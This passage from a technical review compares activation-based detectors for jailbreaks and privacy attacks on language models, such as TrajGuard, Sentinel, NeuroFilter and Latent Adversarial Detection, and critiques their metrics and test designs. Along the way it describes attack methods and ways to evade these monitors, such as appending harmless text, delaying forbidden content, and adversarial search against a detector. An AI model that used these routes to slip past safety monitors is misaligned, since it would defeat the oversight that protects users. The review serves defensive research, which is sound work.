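A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful model better. Suppose one token in a harmless ten-token prompt favours the harmful model by 3, and each of the other nine favours the harmless model by 0.5. The total is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so s is −0.15. Max pooling would respond to the one suspicious token, but here the other nine outweigh it. The combined detector, PCA-HMM, is not a linear probe.

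Doda set the alarm threshold using only the plain training prompts, without any jailbreaks or XSTest prompts. Each table cell gives the share of jailbreaks flagged, then the share of XSTest prompts flagged.

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 72.2% / 23.0% | 86.9% / 32.5% | 63.6% / 36.0% |
| Maximum over tokens | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
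| PCA-HMM | 98.1% / 9.5% | 97.0% / 15.0% | 97.0% / 6.0% |

PCA-HMM does better than the last-token probe on both measures for all three models, and it catches 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks the last-token probe missed. But the comparison doesn't show that token order matters, because Doda didn't test a probe that averages over the same tokens or an HMM given the tokens in random order. The gain may come from using more tokens, or from training on tokens throughout the prompt.

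The jailbreaks also contain long, stylised templates, so they differ from the XSTest prompts in more than harm. The HMMs were not trained on any templates, but unusual text could still happen to fit the harmful model better. Longer prompts tended to score somewhat higher in most test groups, with rank correlations up to 0.48. Doda presents PCA-HMM as a tool for diagnosing last-token probes and lists length-matched jailbreaks and attackers who adapt to the detector as future work.

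### Familiar and unfamiliar attack methods

The earlier study by Kirch and colleagues suggests that training probes on jailbreaks, as an alternative to changing the readout, works mainly for attack methods already in the training data. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and trained three kinds of probe on the last prompt token: a linear probe, a small neural network and a small transformer (the type of network that language models use).

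When Kirch and colleagues held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn, accuracy dropped for both linear and non-linear probes, so using a non-linear probe did not produce a general jailbreak detector. The exception was a Mistral model that they describe as not fine-tuned for safety, on which all three kinds of probe transferred more consistently.

These probes had a harder task than Doda's because they had to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, so a harmful prompt that the model refused counted as a negative example. A guardrail only has to detect the harmful request, which it may do even when it can't predict whether the model will comply. Poor transfer in this study therefore doesn't mean that new attack methods hide the harm.

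### Watching the reply as the model writes it

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrajGuard* that harm should become easier to detect during the reply, because a model has to work out what a disguised request means in order to answer it. In their successful jailbreaks, activations on average began close to those of harmless text and moved towards those of malicious instructions as the reply went on. The shift came almost immediately in Vicuna-7B and after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifiers mostly labelled harmful replies after Crescendo conversations as harmless, so the shift may not occur in every multi-turn attack.

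TrajGuard is not a linear probe. It compares each activation with two reference groups, built from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. Its developers call it training-free because it doesn't train a network, but it still depends on these labelled examples. At each new token, it works as follows:

1. In each of eight selected layers, average the activations of the last three tokens and use PCA to reduce the result to 64 numbers, z.
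2. Measure the distance from z to the centre of each group and subtract: r = d_benign − d_malicious.
3. Average r over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers, to get r̄.
4. Update a running score: p_t = 0.2 · r̄_t + 0.8 · p_(t−1), starting from 0.
5. If p stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the reply and ask a language model to judge it.

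The distance in step 2 is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the spread of each group into account:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the group's centre and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. In one dimension, d is the number of standard deviations from the centre. If the benign group has centre 0 and standard deviation 1, and the malicious group has centre 4 and standard deviation 2, an activation at 3 gives r = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, and an activation at 1 gives r = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The score r would be linear if the distances were squared and both groups had the same covariance, but TrajGuard estimates a separate covariance for each group, so the boundary is curved.

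The running score reacts more slowly but is more stable, so a single odd token would not trigger the alarm. If r̄ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, p rises to 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74 over the first six tokens. It first passes a threshold of 0.5 (invented for this example) at the fourth token, and the judge runs at the sixth.

By default, the protected model is also the judge. It receives the prompt and the partial reply and must output "SAFE" or "UNSAFE". If it outputs "UNSAFE", the reply ends; otherwise, the model continues the reply and the running score resets to 0.

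### What the 95% measures

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard with 100 harmful requests, 12 attack methods and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report an average detection rate of 95%, calculated as 100% minus the share of attacks that still succeeded, so it includes attacks that would have failed anyway. TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate across the four models from about 65% without any defense to about 5%, a relative reduction of about 92%.

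TrajGuard's advantage over the best text classifier, Qwen3Guard, was smaller. Qwen3Guard read only the prompt, let about 8% of attacks through on average, and did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral-7B. TrajGuard was weakest against requests written in cipher and against DeepInception, which nests the request in fictional scenes. These two attacks had success rates of 6% to 19%. One of the twelve attack methods, ActorAttack, is designed for multi-turn use, and it succeeded 5% to 14% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't report results by turn, so their tests don't show how many turns of warning TrajGuard would give.

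TrajGuard stops a reply after an average of 18 to 33 tokens for most attack methods, about 48 for ActorAttack, and 86 for DeepInception. The tests capped replies at a fixed length. With a cap of 128 tokens, for example, these averages are about 14% to 67% of the longest possible reply. The first 18 tokens may contain little more than an agreement to help, but 86 tokens can hold several sentences of instructions.

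TrajGuard's false positive rate depends heavily on the judge. Without TrajGuard, Vicuna-7B refused 37.0% of the safe XSTest prompts. TrajGuard raised this by 1.5 percentage points and added no refusals on a set of ordinary instructions. Without the judge, it added 18.4 points on the harmless test prompts. Liu and colleagues had set the alarm threshold so that only 0.5% of scores on harmless validation text would exceed it, but that rate is per token, not per reply. The monitor called the judge an average of 0.47 times per XSTest prompt and 0.06 times per ordinary instruction.

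The reported delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token, also measured on Vicuna-7B, includes the judge. In a separate comparison, the full system added 190 milliseconds per reply, and the activation monitor alone added 0.8 milliseconds. Calling the judge every 40 tokens without the monitor added 750 milliseconds. So the cascade saves time mainly by calling the judge less often.

### A linear probe on the first reply tokens

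Mitra (2026) proposed a simpler, linear detector in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. It averages the activations of the first five generated tokens at one layer and applies logistic regression. If the probability of harm exceeds 0.5, the software stops the reply and substitutes a refusal. The main target is prefilling, an attack in which the user writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement, and has the model continue.

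There is currently no usable evidence that this works. In a note dated November 2026, Mitra reports that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including the probe results and the finding that prefilling defeats prompt-based defenses. According to the note, a theoretical argument in the paper still stands. The argument is that a defense that intervenes only when an activation looks unlike harmless text can't catch an attack whose activations look harmless at the layer it checks.

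This is close to true by definition, and it doesn't show that attackers can produce such activations in practice. It also gives no reason to probe early reply tokens rather than prompt tokens, since an attacker might make both look harmless. The design does react sooner than TrajGuard, after five tokens instead of 18 or more. But it stops scoring after those five tokens, so an attacker could ask for a harmless introduction before the forbidden material. TrajGuard keeps scoring until the reply ends.

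### Reading the last token at several layers

Some evidence suggests that the last prompt token is a good place to look after all, provided that the detector reads it at more than one layer. This evidence comes from a different team, Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). Their detector, Sentinel, joins the last token's activations from five to eight layers into one vector and classifies that. The paper describes the classifier as logistic regression in one place and as a network with 100 hidden units in another, so it is unclear whether it is linear.

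To choose the layers, the researchers trained a small neural network on each layer and discarded the layers that separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly. They then added phrases to harmful prompts, such as a claim that the content is fictional, and recorded how each layer's network responded. Phrases at the start of a prompt mostly hurt detection in late layers, while phrases at the end mostly hurt it in middle layers. Sentinel keeps layers that respond differently from one another, so that one layer's network may detect a harmful prompt that another's misses.

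The combination also made deliberate evasion harder. Liu and colleagues gave an attacker full access to the detector and used an algorithm to search for text that would make a harmful prompt look harmless. The search always succeeded against a single layer, after 13.1 steps on average. Against the full Sentinel, it still succeeded in up to 58% of cases within 500 steps.

Across four collections of single prompts, Sentinel's average accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 93.7% on six models. A serious problem with false positives is not visible in these averages. On one collection, Labelled, accuracy was about 84% on every model. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the prompts in Labelled are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored about the same. They also imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90% of the harmless prompts.

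The training data may explain this. Liu and colleagues trained Sentinel on 1,000 sexually explicit image descriptions and 1,000 cheerful sentences about home life. A classifier can separate these two groups almost perfectly without learning much about harm, and it may classify any text that doesn't resemble the cheerful sentences as harmful.

They also report that averaging activations over all tokens, instead of using the last one, reduced accuracy on one collection to 33.2%. This seems to contradict McKenzie and colleagues, who found averaging best and the last token consistently bad, but the two teams used different training data, classifiers and definitions of harm. Accuracy of 33.2% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the averaged classifier transferred badly to the new prompts. It doesn't show that averages lack useful information.

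Without further training, Sentinel distinguished multi-turn jailbreaks from harmless conversations with 97.0% accuracy, a result separate from its single-prompt averages. This is the most direct evidence here that last-token classifiers trained on single prompts can work on conversations. It also fits Husieva and Alvarez's finding that the end of the user's message contains a usable signal.

However, Liu and colleagues don't report the false positive rate for this test or the proportion of attacks in it. If most of the conversations were attacks, a detector that flagged nearly everything could reach a similar accuracy, as happened on Labelled. The attacks and the harmless conversations also come from separate datasets, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. The single accuracy figure also doesn't show at which turn Sentinel would have flagged an attack.

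## NeuroFilter: a linear probe on the change between turns

Sentinel scores the last prompt token and keeps nothing from earlier turns. *NeuroFilter* describes a fully linear detector that reads the same token but scores how its activation has changed since the previous turn. Saswat Das and Ferdinando Fioretto of the University of Virginia released it in January 2026 to stop language-model agents from giving away private information. They later reran many of the tests on more data, so several numbers are different in the revised paper.

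*Get my drift?* (2024) had already used the difference between two activations to detect instructions hidden in outside data. Its detector takes the last-token activation after the model has read only the user's task, and again after the model has also read the data, then computes the difference. Das and Fioretto apply the subtraction to successive turns of a conversation.

### When a disclosure counts as a violation

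The agents in these tests can read someone's private records while they talk to somebody else. Das and Fioretto define violations using contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives it and in what setting. A patient's family history may go to the treating doctor but not to an insurance agent. The operator has to list in advance which attributes each role may learn.

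A conversation counts as an attack if the user seeks something the rules forbid, whether or not the agent reveals it. Most of the experiments use CMPL, a benchmark that *Beyond Jailbreaking* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) introduced. In its insurance scenario, an insurance agent may ask about a patient's policy, latest hospital visit and current conditions, but not about the rest of the medical history. In its scheduling scenario, an interviewer may learn which time slots are free but nothing about the others. CMPL's automated attacker adapts its questions to the agent's answers and succeeded up to 75% of the time.

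### The single-turn probe

The single-turn probe is a logistic regression on the activation at the last prompt token, with separate weights for each layer. Das and Fioretto tested it on GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They generated the prompts with AutoDAN, which evolves crude jailbreaks into more natural ones. For the insurance scenario, they made ten attack prompts for each of four forbidden attributes and an equal number of harmless prompts, then paired every prompt with 200 invented patient profiles, for a total of 16,000 examples. In the revised tests, accuracy was at or close to 100% in all but the first few layers.

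The data split makes this test easier than it looks. The 16,000 examples contain only about 80 different prompts, and the split rules out only identical pairs of prompt and profile, so the same attack prompt can appear in both training and test data with different patients. The January *NeuroFilter* avoids this problem in a test on PrivacyLens, another privacy benchmark, by using separate prompts for training and testing. Accuracy there also reached 100% in many layers. *PrivGate*, a different privacy system, also builds on the finding that models encode privacy sensitivity linearly.

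According to the January version, applying the single-turn probe directly to multi-turn attacks "did not succeed", but neither version gives a figure. Without an AUROC, we can't tell whether the probe ranked the conversations badly or ranked them well and only needed a different threshold, which would be much easier to fix.

### Activation velocity

Write a_t for the activation at the last token of the user's message at turn t, after the model has processed the conversation so far. The activation velocity is

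v_t = (a_t − a_(t−1)) / Δt

The step Δt is always 1, so the velocity equals the drift, a vector with as many entries as the activation.

Das and Fioretto train the probe on complete conversations. They record the activation at each turn, compute the differences (velocities) between neighbouring turns, and fit a logistic regression to them. Each label applies to a whole conversation, so presumably every step of an attack is a positive example, including the step from one innocent question to another.

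The January version of NeuroFilter used the latest layer with the highest training accuracy and usually set the threshold to 0. The revision set the layer and threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the training data and checks the result on the remaining fifth.

In use, the filter adds up the velocity scores from the start of the conversation:

C_t = w·v_1 + w·v_2 + … + w·v_t

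If this sum, the cumulative activation drift, passes the threshold, the software sends a preset refusal before the model generates the first token of its reply.

The earlier two-entry probe, with weights (2, −1), never flagged the conversation that passed through (0.2, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.8, 0.9). The two velocities are (0.3, 0) and (0.3, −0.1), which score 0.6 and 0.7 with the same weights. The drift from the first of these turns to the last is the sum, 1.3, so a filter with threshold 0 raises an alarm.

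### What a linear probe on differences can detect

The velocity score is the difference between two ordinary probe scores. If s_t = w·a_t + b, then

w·v_t = w·a_t − w·a_(t−1) = s_t − s_(t−1)

and the constant b cancels. One velocity on its own can therefore reveal a change but not a level. A user who asks for forbidden records in the first message and keeps asking may produce scores near zero from then on.

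Adding up the velocities restores the level. Each activation between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

C_t = w·a_t − w·a_0

NeuroFilter weights all velocities equally, so their sum is the displacement from the initial activation to the current one, which is how the revised *NeuroFilter* describes cumulative drift. The detector is therefore a linear probe on the current activation, with a starting value subtracted. An operator can store the single number w·a_0 instead of the earlier activations.

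Neither version defines a_0, the activation before the first user message. If a_0 is a vector of zeros, subtracting it has no effect and C_t is an ordinary probe score. If a_0 is the activation after the agent has read its instructions and the patient's file, subtracting it could help. Suppose one patient's file gives a starting score of 2 and another's gives 0. With a fixed threshold on w·a_t, the first conversation would start closer to an alarm, whereas C_t starts at 0 for both.

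Because the weights are equal, a move in one direction and an equal move back also cancel out. The table shows the velocity score of each turn in three invented conversations, and three ways of combining those scores.

| Combination | +1, +1, +1 | +4, −5, +4 | +4, +4, −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as in NeuroFilter | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Last step counts double | 4 | 7 | −2 |
| Size of each step, ignoring its sign | 3 | 13 | 13 |

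NeuroFilter gives all three conversations the same score by the third turn. But it checks the sum at every turn, so with a threshold of 3.5 it would have stopped the second and third conversations at turn 1. The alarm records only whether the sum has ever passed the threshold, and nothing else about the path.

With a separate weight vector u_k for each turn, the sum no longer collapses:

u_1·v_1 + … + u_t·v_t = u_t·a_t − u_1·a_0 − [(u_2 − u_1)·a_1 + … + (u_t − u_(t−1))·a_(t−1)]

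The bracket contains the intermediate activations and disappears only if the weights stop changing. Such a detector is still linear and can distinguish an early move from a late one, but it doesn't need velocities. Each velocity is one activation minus another, so a linear classifier that receives all the activations side by side can learn any of these weightings. Subtraction adds no information, though it may make the weights easier to learn from little data.

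A non-linear step can preserve other features of the path. Ignoring the signs preserves information about detours but not their order, as the last row of the table shows. Kulkarni's path length does something similar with whole vectors. In SafeDream, Yan and colleagues use a CUSUM rule, which adds up turn scores in a way that depends on their order.

NeuroFilter may still be sensitive to the order of the messages, because a_t may already reflect that order. The only memory the filter itself adds is the starting value.

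Training on velocities could still produce better weights than training on positions. Das and Fioretto compared NeuroFilter on Qwen 2.5 32B with a probe trained on the total displacement at each turn. The displacement probe made no errors on the CMPL test conversations but missed two Crescendo attacks. NeuroFilter caught all the Crescendo attacks but raised one false alarm on CMPL. Das and Fioretto call the comparison preliminary, and a difference of two or three conversations is too small to favour either method.

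### Detection and false alarms

The table compares the two probes for the insurance scenario. The detection rates come from the revised tests, which used Qwen 2.5 7B for single prompts and Qwen 2.5 32B for conversations, so the columns are not a controlled comparison.

| | Single-turn probe | Velocity probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Activation after one prompt | Changes in activation between turns |
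| Attacks of its own kind missed | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless cases flagged | 0% of prompts | Probably 5% of conversations |
| Result on multi-turn attacks | Failed, no figure given | Caught all CMPL attacks within 3 turns |
| Operations per check | 7,170 | 10,240 |

The paper lists the velocity probe's false positive rate as 0.05 in a column of percentages. The test set has at most 20 harmless conversations, so the rate can't be 0.05%. It must be a fraction, meaning that the probe flagged one harmless conversation in 20. The probe caught every attack, but the test set also has at most 20 attacks. A filter that misses 14% of attacks would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

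False alarms were more common on GPT-OSS 20B, where the filter flagged 25% of the harmless conversations at turn 2. Most of those flags disappeared at later turns, but by then a deployed filter would have triggered a refusal in at least a quarter of the harmless conversations.

Das and Fioretto also tested the filter against an attack method absent from its training data. GPT-4o mini carried out live Crescendo attacks aimed at the same forbidden attributes. With the cross-validated threshold, the filter on GPT-OSS 20B missed 55% of the attacks after 20 turns. With the threshold at 0, it flagged every attack within ten turns on all three models, and the main drawback was that one harmless conversation on GPT-OSS 20B stayed flagged for seven turns instead of four. As with other probes in this reference, the learned direction transferred to new attacks better than the threshold did.

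The January version already used a default threshold of 0, so Das and Fioretto did not choose it only to fit the Crescendo results. With this threshold, any net movement in the direction of w triggers the alarm.

The other guardrails did badly in the insurance scenario. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier from Meta, flagged none of the attacks, even with the privacy rules in its prompt. A set of language-model firewalls let through only 2.5% of the attacks but also removed information the agent needed, so the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks. We can't learn much about the value of activations from either comparison. For that, Das and Fioretto would need to compare NeuroFilter with a text classifier trained on the same conversations.

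NeuroFilter's advantage in computation is clearer. Each check takes one weighted sum over 5,120 entries, or about 10,000 operations, compared with 2.67 trillion for Llama Guard and almost 94 trillion for the firewalls. These figures exclude the agent's own processing of the message, which happens anyway. The reported delay of 3.22 nanoseconds would require more than three trillion operations per second, so it looks like a theoretical minimum rather than a measurement. Even a delay thousands of times longer would be negligible next to Llama Guard's half a second.

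### Whether the alarm comes before the disclosure

In principle, *NeuroFilter* sets the right target, which is for the filter to raise an alarm no later than the turn in which the agent first leaks a secret. An alarm in that same turn counts as a success because the filter acts before the agent replies.

Only the January version compares the timing of alarms and leaks, and it had six test attacks per scenario. In the insurance scenario, the filter classified every test conversation correctly by turn 4, the same turn as the earliest leak. In the scheduling scenario, it did so by turn 6, and the earliest leak came at turn 15. The filter could therefore have blocked all the recorded leaks, at the latest on the turn of the leak in insurance and at least nine turns before it in scheduling. Das and Fioretto don't report the detection lead for each conversation, so the average lead can't be compared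 with that of other detectors.

The revised tests show when each alarm occurred but not when each leak did. Catching all CMPL attacks within three turns is probably early enough, because the earliest leak in the January sample came at turn 4. Catching Crescendo attacks within ten turns may not be, because one Crescendo conversation that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied reached its goal at turn 4.

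The turn where the leak occurs can also be too late to use as a reference point. *Beyond Jailbreaking* found that leaks often build up through partial disclosures that look harmless individually, so an agent may have given away much of a secret before any single reply counts as a leak.

### From private records to dangerous content

The weights from a privacy probe are unlikely to detect requests for dangerous content. Das and Fioretto found that the privacy directions for insurance and scheduling were almost at right angles in Qwen 2.5 32B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.16 in the January version and about 0 in the revision. They also trained a general harmfulness probe on 2,000 jailbreaks and 2,000 harmless prompts. In the revised test, its accuracy on single-turn privacy attacks against GPT-OSS 20B never exceeded 65% (guessing would give about 50%). This result gives little reason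 to expect a privacy probe to detect harmful requests.

The method might transfer even if the weights don't, and *NeuroFilter* includes one test of this on Fractured SORRY-Bench, a collection of mosaic attacks. In a mosaic attack, the attacker splits a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless, then combines the answers. The requests cover subjects including hate speech, criminal advice and sexually explicit content. The test used 450 attacks and 450 harmless conversations, with 60% for training. Accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. In cross-validation, accuracy averaged across turns was between 86.8% and 88.8% for the three models.

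This result is more modest than the perfect scores on CMPL, but more useful for jailbreak detection. If an accuracy of 87% means equal error rates for attacks and harmless conversations, the filter wrongly flags 13% of harmless conversations at a typical turn, and would flag a larger share at least once. The result is also little evidence that the filter can give early warning. An attacker needs the answers to all the questions in a mosaic attack, so Das and Fioretto place the leak at the final turn and count any alarm during the conversation as in time.

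Privacy may be easier for a linear probe than dangerous content because the forbidden subjects form a short list. Das and Fioretto trained separate probes for the forbidden attributes in the insurance scenario and combined their directions into one. The combined probe was more than 90% accurate on single prompts in most later layers, which suggests that it mainly detects mentions of those attributes. Because dangerous content has no such list, Das and Fioretto suggest training several velocity probes, one for each kind of harm.

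The CMPL tests also don't require the probe to learn contextual integrity. Every user in the insurance scenario is an insurance agent, so the same attributes are forbidden in every conversation and the probe doesn't need information about the user's role. A harder test would have doctors and insurance agents ask for the same records and give their requests opposite labels.

### Harmless changes of subject

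The filter counts only the part of the velocity along w, so a large velocity does not trigger it by itself. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity with w of about 0.014 in magnitude. If changes of subject moved the activation in random directions, even a big jump would barely affect C_t.

Real changes of subject are not random with respect to w, because the probe learned w from differences in subject. The risky changes are those that move towards a forbidden subject for a permitted reason. An insurance agent might move from billing details to the patient's current conditions, which the rules allow but which are close to the forbidden medical history. A user might ask what the agent is not permitted to disclose. In a jailbreak detector, the same could happen when a chemistry student moves from the history of explosives to reaction rates, or when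 a nurse moves from the week's rota to overdoses.

Changes unrelated to the subject, such as switching language, pasting in a long document or moving from prose to code, could also shift the last-token activation considerably. Whether they shift it along w depends on the training conversations. The CMPL conversations, which consist of insurance claims and meeting requests, probably contain few such changes. Das and Fioretto did not test the filter on harmless conversations with abrupt changes of any kind.

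A threshold of 0 makes this more concerning. In the January tests, harmless conversations drifted in the opposite direction to attacks, so 0 separated the two groups well, but the harmless users all had the same few tasks. Training doesn't determine the sign of the drift in conversations about other things, so the filter could flag a large share of them over very small movements.

The scores of two turns are also comparable only if w represents the same concept at both. Lampinen and colleagues showed that this condition can fail for factuality, where a conversation reversed the ranking of true and false answers. If a privacy direction changed in a similar way, C_t could rise even if the user's questions stayed the same.

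Attackers could exploit this cancellation. The sum depends on the latest activation, so a user who ends a forbidden request with a long harmless passage may bring the score back down before the filter checks it, as Doda's templates did with single-prompt probes. Subtracting a starting value would not prevent this.

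## Latent Adversarial Detection: measuring how far a conversation travels

*Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, April 2026) adds up the lengths of the activation's steps, which can't cancel out as NeuroFilter's signed scores can. Kulkarni reasons that an attacker has to lead the model through several phases: building trust, steering towards the forbidden subject, and finally asking for it. If each change of phase moves the activation to a new region, the activation should travel farther in an attack than in a harmless conversation, even if it ends close to where it began. Kulkarni calls this "adversarial restlessness".

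### Five measurements of movement

The detector takes one activation, v_t, at the end of each user turn and computes five numbers from it and the earlier activations. Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last two columns give the results for a conversation with activations (1, 0), (4, 4) and (4, 0).

| Feature | Definition | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
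|---|---|---|---|
| Drift size | d_t = ‖v_t − v_(t−1)‖ | 5 | 4 |
| Cosine similarity | cos(v_t, v_(t−1)) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cumulative drift | C_t = d_2 + … + d_t | 5 | 9 |
| Drift acceleration | d_t − d_(t−1) | 5 | −1 |
| Mean drift | C_t / (t − 1) | 5 | 4.5 |

The first step is (3, 4), with length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The second is (0, −4), with length 4, so the path length, or cumulative drift, is 9. The net displacement is (4, 0) − (1, 0) = (3, 0), with length 3. Cumulative drift would also have been 3 if the activation had gone straight from the first point to the last, so the detour adds the other 6.

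At turn 1 there is no earlier activation, so Kulkarni sets the cosine to 1 and the other four features to 0. Acceleration compares only the sizes of two steps, so it is zero when the steps are the same size, even if the direction changes sharply.

Four of the five features ignore direction, and the fifth, the cosine, measures only how much the activation's direction has changed, not what it has changed towards. Kulkarni found that the direction of drift carried no consistent signal and that only its size mattered. NeuroFilter relies on direction, but it only had to recognise a short list of forbidden attributes, whereas Kulkarni's attacks use six techniques across 20 subject areas, so one direction may not fit them all. The disadvantage of ignoring direction is that harmless conversations can also travel far, for example when a user moves from a tax return to a birthday cake to a Python error.

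### Decision trees instead of a weighted sum

At each user turn, an XGBoost classifier takes the whole activation and the five features and outputs a probability that the turn is adversarial. The detector flags the conversation if this probability exceeds 0.5 on any turn. The detector is not a linear probe, because although subtracting one activation from another is linear, computing lengths and cosines is not, and neither is the classifier.

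XGBoost builds decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to single inputs, such as whether cumulative drift is above 7, and outputs a number. XGBoost fits the first tree to the labels, then fits each new tree to reduce the remaining errors. Kulkarni uses 300 trees, each with at most six tests in a row. The classifier adds their outputs and converts the total into a probability.

The trees can therefore make one feature's effect depend on another. For example, a long path might raise their score only if some entry of the activation is also high, whereas a linear probe would add the same amount for the long path regardless. This flexibility also lets the trees learn accidental patterns in the training data, and some of Kulkarni's results suggest that they did.

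A second version of the detector compresses the activation to 128 numbers with a small network trained to place activations with the same label close together. The trees then take those numbers and the five features as input.

### Scripts, real chats and staged attacks

The training and test data come from three sources. For the first, Kulkarni had the language model Qwen3-235B write 1,922 conversations, 1,125 of them for training. The instructions specified the attack technique, the subject and roughly how many turns each phase should have. The techniques include gradual escalation, trust building and splitting a harmful plan into separate questions. The harmless conversations cover similar subjects, such as how to secure a power grid, so that a classifier can't succeed by recognising the subject alone.

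Qwen3-235B also labelled every turn as benign, pivoting or adversarial. In a pivoting turn, the user steers towards the harmful goal without openly asking for it. In a typical escalation, the user asks how monitoring tools detect suspicious activity (pivoting), and later how to test a system without creating noise (adversarial). The pivoting label is meant to train the detector to recognise an attack before the user openly asks for something harmful.

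To check the labels, Kulkarni had three other language models relabel 50 conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 to 0.69 between their labels and the originals, and 0.75 to 0.78 among the three models. The labels differed most on pivoting turns.

Qwen3-235B wrote both sides of these conversations. The four models whose activations Kulkarni probed (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B) only read the finished scripts. The synthetic tests therefore measure how a model's activations respond to the text of an attack, not whether the attack would have worked on that model. Kulkarni argues that activations show when someone is steering the model, whereas the text shows only that the subject is sensitive. The scripts can't establish this, because the probed model wrote none of the replies.

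The second source is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of a million real conversations from a free website where visitors tried out and compared 25 language models. The conversations average two turns, but Kulkarni kept only English ones with at least seven user turns, and used 1,200 for training and 800 for testing.

The third source is *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), in which human annotators played the attacker against one of three chat models. They followed one of seven strategies, such as role play or a false argument, and adapted each message to the model's last reply. Kulkarni used 300 of these dialogues for training and 200 for testing. All 500 count as attacks, and the lack of harmless conversations makes the results on this source hard to interpret.

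### Detection on familiar sources

On the synthetic test conversations, a classifier that received only the current activation caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five features raised this to 93.8%. The current activation already depends on the earlier turns, so the gain suggests that an explicit record of movement gives the classifier information it could not easily extract from the activation alone.

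Kulkarni then trained on all three sources together. Each cell below gives the share of attacks caught, followed by the share of harmless conversations flagged.

| Model | Synthetic | LMSYS | SafeDialBench | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.2% / 0.5% | 58.3% / 6.9% | 99.5% / – | 85.3% / 4.0% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 93.9% / 1.0% | 56.1% / 4.9% | 100% / – | 87.7% / 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% / 2.0% | 55.3% / 5.4% | 100% / – | 89.4% / 2.4% |
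| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.3% / 1.5% | 52.3% / 4.9% | 99.5% / – | 87.3% / 2.9% |

The headline result is 89.4% detection at a 2.4% false positive rate, for Qwen 2.5 32B. For LMSYS, Kulkarni's summary gives a range of 47% to 71%, which is wider than the range in the table.

The combined false-alarm rate of 2.4% doesn't fit the other figures in its row. The test set has 634 harmless LMSYS conversations, and a 5.4% false-alarm rate on these means about 34 false alarms. Even if all 797 synthetic test conversations were harmless, which they are not, the combined rate would be about 3.5%. The separate and combined figures may come from different training runs. If they don't, the true combined rate is higher than 2.4%.

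The detector still looks much better than the text-based alternatives in the same test. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 95.2% of attacks but flagged 76.3% of harmless conversations. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on Kulkarni's data, caught 95.1% and flagged 58.6%. However, both caught more attacks than the activation probes, and a higher threshold would have lowered both their detection rates and their false positive rates. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same false positive rate. It should also include a strong language model trained on the same conversations, because word frequencies discard word order.

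### Unfamiliar sources, coarser labels and other models

The detector did badly on sources absent from its training data. When Kulkarni trained only on synthetic conversations, the probes flagged 97% to 99% of harmless LMSYS conversations, depending on the model. Leaving out one source at a time gave these results on the missing source:

| Source left out of training | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
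|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |
| LMSYS | 100% | 100% |
| SafeDialBench | 0% | None to test |

On SafeDialBench, detection rises from 0% to nearly 100% once the training data include 300 of its dialogues. All of those dialogues are attacks, so a classifier can get every one right by recognising the source, perhaps from the annotators' style or the replies of the three chat models, without learning anything about attacks. To rule this out, the same annotators would have to write harmless dialogues too. Until then, the near-perfect results are weak evidence of attack detection, and they also raise the combined detection rate.

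The LMSYS failure may have a similar cause. Without LMSYS in the training data, every harmless example is a script written by the same language model. Real users make typing errors, change the subject and paste in text, so the activations from their conversations may differ from anything the trees have learned to classify as harmless.

Adding real conversations to the training data reduced the false positive rate from 97–99% to 2–4%. Kulkarni concludes that operators need labelled examples from their own traffic and should retrain when false alarms increase. Retraining is practical because it takes under 30 seconds once the software has stored the activations. But operators can label only the attacks they find, and the leave-one-out results suggest that the detector may miss a new kind of attack completely.

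The form of the labels also matters. On synthetic data, probes trained on turn-by-turn labels with three phases had a detection rate of 96% to 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5% to 2%. When Kulkarni replaced these with a single label for the whole conversation, the probes caught every attack but flagged 50% to 59% of harmless conversations.

The reason is that the steering in the synthetic attacks begins about 81% of the way through on average, so most of an attack consists of ordinary questions. A conversation-level label marks all of those questions as adversarial, which teaches the classifier to flag ordinary questions. Because one flagged turn is enough to flag a conversation, many harmless conversations trigger an alarm. The training set makes this worse because, as the published totals imply, it contains about 885 synthetic attacks and only 240 synthetic harmless conversations.

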